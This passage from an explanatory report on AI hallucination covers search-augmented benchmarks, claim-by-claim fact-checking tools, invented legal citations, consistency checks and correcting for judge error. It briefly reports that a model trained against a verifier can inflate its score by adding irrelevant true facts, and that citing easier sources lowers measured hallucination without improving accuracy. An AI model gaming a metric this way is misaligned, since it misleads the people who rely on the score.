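| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of the failed references for both models. Because the judge is strict, some of the remaining failures were probably real papers with a wrong detail.

Unsupported claims were much harder to get rid of. GPT-5.2 cited real references that didn't support its claims almost as often with search as without it. But it cited more real references with search, so the share that didn't support its claims fell from 66 to 49 percent. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74 to 24 percent.

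The researchers offer two reasons for this pattern. Titles and authors' names appear all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. Many papers are also available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may therefore have had only the abstract, and can fill in the rest from memory. The judge could open PDFs, so it often had more of the source than the model did.

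The choice of sources probably explains part of the gap between the two models. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopaedic pages far more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. An encyclopaedia article is short and easy to open, so a claim based on it is more likely to pass. A system can therefore lower its hallucination rate on this test by citing easier sources, even if it is no more accurate on the subject. For a question about research, the original paper is usually the better source.

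An unsupported claim with a real reference is worse for a reader than an invented reference, because somebody has to read the paper to discover that it doesn't contain the claim. A quick search is enough to discover that a paper doesn't exist.

### Where search made no difference

The failure rate was higher with search than without it in two cases, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming. Both increases could be chance, because with this number of claims and answers, a gap of that size would appear about one time in five even if search had no effect.

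Oddly, search did nothing for GPT-5.2 on law, though it removed 23 points of errors on research. There may have been less to fix in law, because lawyers and students quote the leading cases and statutes all over the web and the model had learned many of them. Another possible reason is that the model was told to cite the exact page of a ruling. A search may turn up a summary of the decision without page numbers, and the model then has to supply them from memory. The paper tests neither explanation.

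GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions also depended on how long it reasoned. Without search, the rate was 46.4 percent with no reasoning, 28.8 percent at the low setting, 33.5 percent at medium and 25.7 percent at high. Going from no reasoning to the high setting lowered the rate by more than 20 points without any new sources. Adding search at the medium setting did not lower it.

In programming, search halved GPT-5.2's failure rate, with improvements in all four languages. So the web contains the information needed, and the increase in Opus 4.5's failure rate must come from what it searched for or how it used the results. Most of that increase came from Elixir, a less common language, where the rate rose from 23.3 to 32.0 percent. Search results for such a language may include code for an older version of a package, which would lead a model to use functions that no longer exist.

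All of these models date from 2025. As newer models answer more questions correctly from memory, search will have fewer errors to remove, and the comparison will more often show no benefit, even if retrieval works as well as before.

### Chatbots and live claims

*HalluHard* checks whether a model's answers match the sources it cites, but not whether those sources are right. For the report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, an independent British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions about current affairs every day for ten weeks. They then annotated repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff wrote their own benchmark answers and scored the chatbots on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency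 and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented old information as current or missed changes to policies or figures. Several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

An answer can cite its source accurately and still contain errors like these. An accurate quotation from an official page about England would give the person in Cardiff the wrong answer, and a quotation from an outdated Welsh page could too. Outdated answers can also come from the model's training, and a user often can't tell whether the source or the training caused the error.

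The title of the report refers to answers that changed from one day to the next. Full Fact found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Answers can change because the model picks its tokens partly at random, search results shift as new pages appear, and companies update their products without much notice. A test that asks each question once would miss these changes. Suppose a chatbot has an 80 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly each day, independently of other days. Two people who ask on different days will get contradictory answers 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and only about one week in five will pass without a wrong answer.

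Live questions also make the answer key harder to maintain. When a government changes a benefit rate, the old answer becomes wrong, so the key's maintainers have to date each reference answer and keep revising it. Otherwise the test will penalise chatbots that give the current rate.

Chatbots did worse on newer claims. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple chatbots gave misinformation when its staff asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online, on subjects such as wars, the royal family and AI-generated images. This happened both before and after the charity had published its own articles on the claims.

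Before anyone publishes a fact check of a new fake, most pages that match a query about it may come from people who believe it. A model that summarises them faithfully will repeat the falsehood, with citations. Once the fact check is online, a lack of good sources can't explain the errors. The chatbot may not have searched, the search may have ranked other pages higher, or the model may have given the fact check no more weight than the posts it debunked.

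This is consistent with the better results on voter ID and asylum support. Those subjects have been in the news for years, and official guidance and detailed reporting on them are easy to find, whereas neither exists for a fake image that is two days old.

### Which questions benefit

The case for retrieval is strongest for short questions with one settled answer that is easy to find. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1 percent of SimpleQA questions right, according to *HalluHard*. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 got about half of them right, apparently without search. The two tests didn't use identical settings, but a gap of about 45 points is far too large for that to explain. About 3 percent of SimpleQA's answers are thought to be wrong, so errors in the answer key could account for more than half of the remaining failures.

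Search tools also helped on a factual benchmark from Google, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Hacks/Hackers cautions that a Google model came first on Google's own test, although the company kept some questions private to discourage tuning, and that journalists' real questions are messier than benchmark questions.

Retrieval has few errors to correct on subjects that the web covers thoroughly. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 family models hallucinate only around 1 percent of their claims without search.

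Models need help most with obscure facts. *HalluHard* includes a side experiment with 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items but make up answers about the obscure ones. The project's website calls this a "dangerous middle zone", where a question seems answerable because the model has seen traces of the subject. A chatbot may also be likely to skip the search for these questions, since many products let the model decide whether to search.

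Retrieval reduces errors but still leaves many when the answer is a detail inside a long document. On the research and medical questions, which are of this kind, retrieval cut failures by 54 to 56 points for Opus 4.5 and by 23 to 25 points for GPT-5.2. Better access to full texts should help, because the information exists but the systems often fail to reach it or read it closely.

Reading sources more accurately would help less with breaking news, because the only pages about a claim may be wrong. In that case, the best answer is that no reliable source has confirmed the claim yet. A chatbot can give that answer only if its developers have taught it to judge how reliable sources are as well as cite them.

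## How can a model's statements be checked against sources?

Most long answers mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer isn't very useful. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40 percent of the sentences in short biographies written by ChatGPT contained both supported and unsupported information. Fact-checkers, whether people or programs, therefore usually check one claim at a time.

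### Splitting an answer into claims

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Look for evidence in a chosen source, such as an encyclopaedia or the web.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Suppose a model writes this biography of a fossil collector: "Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. She and her brother Joseph found an ichthyosaur there, and in 1833 she discovered the first complete plesiosaur. She learned to swim as a child." The checker's only source is an encyclopaedia article, which dates the plesiosaur discovery to 1823 and doesn't mention swimming.

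| Claim, rewritten to make sense alone | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis | supported |
| Mary Anning was born in 1799 | supported |
| Mary Anning and her brother Joseph found an ichthyosaur at Lyme Regis | supported |
| Mary Anning discovered the first complete plesiosaur in 1833 | contradicted |
| Mary Anning learned to swim as a child | silent |

The article supports three of the five claims, so the score is 60 percent. If the checker judged whole sentences instead, the biography would score 33 percent, because only the first of its three sentences is entirely right. The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. Splitting the plesiosaur claim into a correct claim about the discovery and a wrong one about the year would raise the score to four out of six, or 67 percent.

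The rewriting in step 2 matters because a program can't search for evidence that "she learned to swim" without knowing who "she" is. If it replaces "she" with the wrong name, it will check a claim that the model never made.

A source may contradict a statement or just not mention it. If a source leaves out whether Mary Anning could swim, the statement that she could may well be true, since she grew up by the sea. Many scoring systems label both kinds of statement "unsupported", so the hallucinations they count are statements that the source doesn't support, which aren't necessarily false.

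The percentage also takes no account of what an answer leaves out. A biography that gave only Anning's birthplace would score 100 percent. One remedy is to combine the share of supported claims, P, with a measure of detail, R:

R = min(1, S / K)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number that a good answer should contain. With K = 20, the three-sentence biography gets 0.24 and the one-claim biography gets 0.10.

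### From FActScore to agents that read whole documents

Min and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and used a language model to list the claims in each biography. Annotators corrected the lists, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58 percent of ChatGPT's claims and 71 percent of those from PerplexityAI, which searched the web. When two annotators checked the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims.

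Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. A program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model checks whether they support the claim. Its overall scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. More than 2 percent of its individual verdicts could still be wrong, because opposite mistakes cancel out in the overall score.

SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with up to five web searches per claim. It reads only the snippets on the results page, so it can reject a true claim if the evidence is further down the document, as *HalluHard* points out. VeriScore, also from 2024, skips opinions and other unverifiable statements. Later systems mostly try to search more efficiently. FIRE stops searching once it can judge a claim, and *EAVer* (2026) trains one model to group related claims, search, reuse evidence and give the verdicts.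 VeriFastScore extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass, and its scores correlate strongly with VeriScore's, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

These methods work less well on research reports, where the evidence for a claim may be spread over several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier for such reports, called DeepFact-Eval. It uses the whole report as context, searches widely and summarises the documents it finds. It then runs detailed queries on each document, because a summary may leave out details needed to judge the claim. If there is still not enough evidence, it searches again.

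Huang and colleagues compared verifiers on 621 claims that experts had labelled. All the systems in the table used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 except the last:

| Verifier | Verdicts that match the label | Supported claims that it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% |

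About 60 percent of these claims are supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have outperformed SAFE and VeriScore. Both rejected most of the supported claims, usually because their searches did not find the evidence.

VeriScore did much better in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), where it matched the consensus of two human labelers on 84 percent of 300 claims from ordinary long answers. An agreement figure is therefore informative only for the kind of claim tested.

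The DeepFact-Eval figures are probably somewhat too high. Experts had revised the labels in three rounds by reviewing claims where an AI verifier disagreed with the existing label, and DeepFact-Eval was the verifier in two of those rounds. As with the word-sense key that GPT-5.5 helped to correct, the revisions could bring the labels closer to the verifier's answers but hardly move them further away. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6 percent of the original labels. Its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7 percent after the researchers reviewed the disagreements. Because they didn't review the claims where DeepFact-Eval and the labels agreed, the true figure probably lies between the two.

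Thorough checking is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten would reduce the cost of that report to about $63, but it lowers accuracy from 83.4 to 76.3 percent.

### Checking a citation

A citation needs a separate check that the cited work exists, that it is the work the citation describes, and that it supports the claim. Invented citations in court filings show why all three parts of the check are necessary.

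A model's statements have to be checked against a record that the model didn't write, because a model that has invented a source can also invent its contents. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public tracker, describes an example from *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about an injury claim against an airline. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

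*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the tracker had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The tracker generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it misses false citations that no court noticed or mentioned.

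The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the decline may come from delays in recording. The tracker listed 1,455 cases on 17 May. If the quarterly figures cover all cases and are grouped by decision date, courts had by then decided about 1,630 of the cases now listed, so about 175 had not yet been added. The counts for the latest quarters will probably also rise as late cases are added.

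The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, because a real case cited for the wrong point looks normal until someone reads it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, tested how well AI can find both invented cases and misused ones. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers widely used AI, and planted five types of error. They also included several hundred statements about cases from an older AI-generated dataset. GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, caught the following shares:

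| Question | Type of error | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | No such case | 100% |
| Is it the one described? | The reference leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| Does it support the claim? | The quotation isn't word for word | 82.6% |
| Does it support the claim? | The case doesn't stand for the stated point | 84.0% |
| Does it support the claim? | The cited page is wrong | 18.2% |

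The first two types need only a database lookup, while the others require the text of the decision. The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official ones. The checker also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves, such as a wrong volume number. Liu and colleagues don't state in their summary how many correct citations GPT-5 wrongly flagged, and a court would need to know that before using it to screen filings.

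The same researchers asked eight generations of free ChatGPT models for legal drafts and checked over 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. This result seems to conflict with Charlotin's explanation, but GPT-5.1 is a year old, and many lawyers use paid tools that search for cases. People may also have become more careful as courts imposed penalties.

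A citation can pass all three checks and still mislead. A higher court may have overturned the cited decision, or a new edition may have replaced the cited medical guideline. Lawyers check whether a decision still stands by using a citator, a database that records how later decisions treated a case. Hicks adds that AI-written briefs sometimes concede points unnecessarily or drop strong arguments, which only a lawyer who knows the case would notice.

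Courts have begun to require such checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

### Checks that need no source

When no source is available, or there is too little time to search for one, asking the model the same question several times can still reveal a guess. Guesses tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Kalai's birthday.

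Comparing the wording of the answers isn't enough. "Warsaw" and "the capital of Poland" are different words for the same place. Semantic entropy, a measure that researchers at Oxford introduced in 2023, deals with this by grouping answers according to meaning:

1. Ask the question several times in separate conversations, at a temperature above 0 so that the answers can vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model usually makes this decision.
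3. Work out the share of answers in each group, and calculate

H = −Σ p_g × ln p_g

where p_g is the share of answers in group g. The original version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it, but counting answers is simpler and doesn't require access to those probabilities.

If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. The more evenly they spread over different meanings, the higher it gets. Here are some invented results for questions asked ten times:

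| Answers, grouped by meaning | H |
|---|---|
| 10 correct | 0 |
| 9 correct, 1 wrong | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 in four groups | 1.28 |
| 10 different answers | 2.30 |
| 10 with the same wrong answer | 0 |

The method works well for facts that the model never learned and can't work out. If a model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, ten attempts at a person's birthday will all differ about 88 percent of the time, which makes it obvious that the model is guessing.

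The last row shows the method's main weakness, which is that consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that learned a common misconception from its training text may repeat it every time, and a chatbot that keeps finding the same outdated web page may keep repeating the outdated information.

Models often give the same wrong answer twice. Kalai and colleagues had four models withhold answers that disagreed with a second attempt, which removed only a third to two thirds of the wrong answers. Most of the remaining errors were presumably repeated in both attempts.

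High entropy can also be a false alarm. If someone asks for the name of a Welsh castle, ten different answers may all be right. Deciding how much variation is too much also requires a set of questions with known answers.

A second approach uses classifiers that read signals inside the model, such as the "hallucination neuron" classifiers described earlier. They need one attempt instead of ten, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use them. They can also be unreliable in subject areas they weren't trained on.

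These classifiers share at least part of the weakness of consistency checks, since neither method compares the answer with anything outside the model. The classifiers can detect whether the model recognises a name, or whether it gives one answer a much higher probability than the alternatives. If the model learned a false statement as firmly as a true one, these signals may be the same for both.

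### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An automatic judge makes two kinds of mistake, missing false claims and flagging true ones. Its raw count can be corrected if people have measured how often it does each. Suppose that a judge catches 80 percent of false claims and passes 90 percent of true ones, and that it flags 20 percent of a model's claims. Let f be the real share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the judge catches and t the share of true claims that it passes. The flagged share q is then

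q = s × f + (1 − t) × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1) = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.143

So about 14 percent of the claims are false, not 20 percent. Out of 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 114 | 29 | 143 |
| True claims | 86 | 771 | 857 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 114 of the 200 flagged claims (57 percent) are false. Passed claims are much more reliable, with fewer than 4 percent false.

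These rates are realistic for a good verifier. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 accepted 88 percent of the supported claims on its own benchmark, and its published results imply that it caught between 75 and 80 percent of the unsupported ones.

The same judge becomes less useful as the model under test improves:

| Real share of false claims | Share flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
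| 50% | 45% | 89% |
| 14.3% | 20% | 57% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 14% |

Because the judge wrongly flags 10 percent of true claims, a model that never made a mistake would still appear to hallucinate 10 percent of its claims. Wrong labels in an answer key cause the same problem, and they also matter most when models are nearly perfect.

The correction needs accurate estimates of the two rates, which have to be measured on claims that people have labelled. If the judge passes 85 percent of true claims rather than 90, the corrected figure falls from 14 to 8 percent, and if it passes 95 percent, the figure rises to 20 percent. A sample of 100 hand-checked true claims would leave the pass rate uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, so a reliable correction needs several hundred. The rates can also differ between subjects and between models, and applying the same correction to all of them may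 then rank the models in the wrong order.

### What audits of judges have found

In their audit of VeriScore, Amatya and colleagues looked at the claims on which their two human annotators agreed. VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected, so its scores are probably too low. It accepted 35 percent of the claims in one small model's biographies. If the audit's rates hold there, about 57 percent of those claims are supported (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35).

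Other choices changed the results as much. When the researchers checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points, mostly because the article didn't mention things found on other websites. Two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. On TruthfulQA, a test with short answers, replacing the judge with another model changed up to a third of the verdicts. Each of these choices moved the scores more than any of the five training methods the study was designed to compare.

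VeriScore also gives credit for true statements that don't answer the question. About two fifths of the long answers contained such statements. A model trained to score highly can raise its score by adding irrelevant facts, and one of the five methods rewarded this behavior.

Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. Amatya and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on 78 percent of the claims, less often than VeriScore agreed with their consensus. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims in AI-written news reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39. They mostly agreed on the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard, such as how much evidence justifies "most states". Disagreements over the labels in *Peerify* (2026), a set of claims from peer reviews, were also mostly small. Automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3 percent of 300 claims, and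 on 97 percent if a one-step difference, such as "supported" instead of "partially supported", counts as a match. Yet no verifier tested on those claims was right more than 38 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues measured how well experts check claims on their own. They had specialists with PhD-level knowledge check reports on questions from their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The experts judged 60.8 percent of these correctly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent. The experts' score means they accepted between 33 and 56 of the planted errors.

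The experts did better when they could examine an AI agent's verdict and evidence. In the first round, the agent was right about 40 claims that the experts had got wrong, and the experts corrected 32. The agent was wrong about 23 claims that the experts had got right, and the experts switched to the wrong answer on 4. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, accuracy reached 90.9 percent. Some of that gain may come from the extra time, since the experts returned to the same claims in each round. On the 16 claims that both the expert and the first agent got wrong, the first round never led the expert to the right answer.

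### Where to start when time is short

Nobody can check every claim in a long answer, and the evidence suggests this order:

1. **Pick the claims that matter.** These are the ones that would change a decision if they were wrong. Among them, start with obscure subjects and with claims near the end. In Min and colleagues' study, the share of supported claims in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the least known, and later claims were less accurate than earlier ones.
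2. **Look up the references.** This takes seconds, and it reliably exposes works that don't exist or don't match their description. Use a library catalogue, a court database or a search engine, not the chatbot that supplied the reference.
3. **Read the passage behind each important claim.** A lookup can't show whether a source supports the claim, and chatbots with web search often cite real works that don't. Numbers, quotations and words such as "all" or "first" deserve the most attention.
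4. **Check that the source still applies.** Look at its date, the country it covers and whether something newer has replaced it.
5. **Search for important claims that have no citation.** If nothing turns up, treat the claim as unconfirmed rather than false.
6. **Use automatic checks on the rest.** Ask the question again in a new conversation, or run a verifier if one is available. Different answers are a good reason to look further, but matching answers prove little. In the example with 1,000 claims, a person who read only the 200 flagged ones would find 114 of the 143 false claims, about four fifths of the errors for a fifth of the reading.
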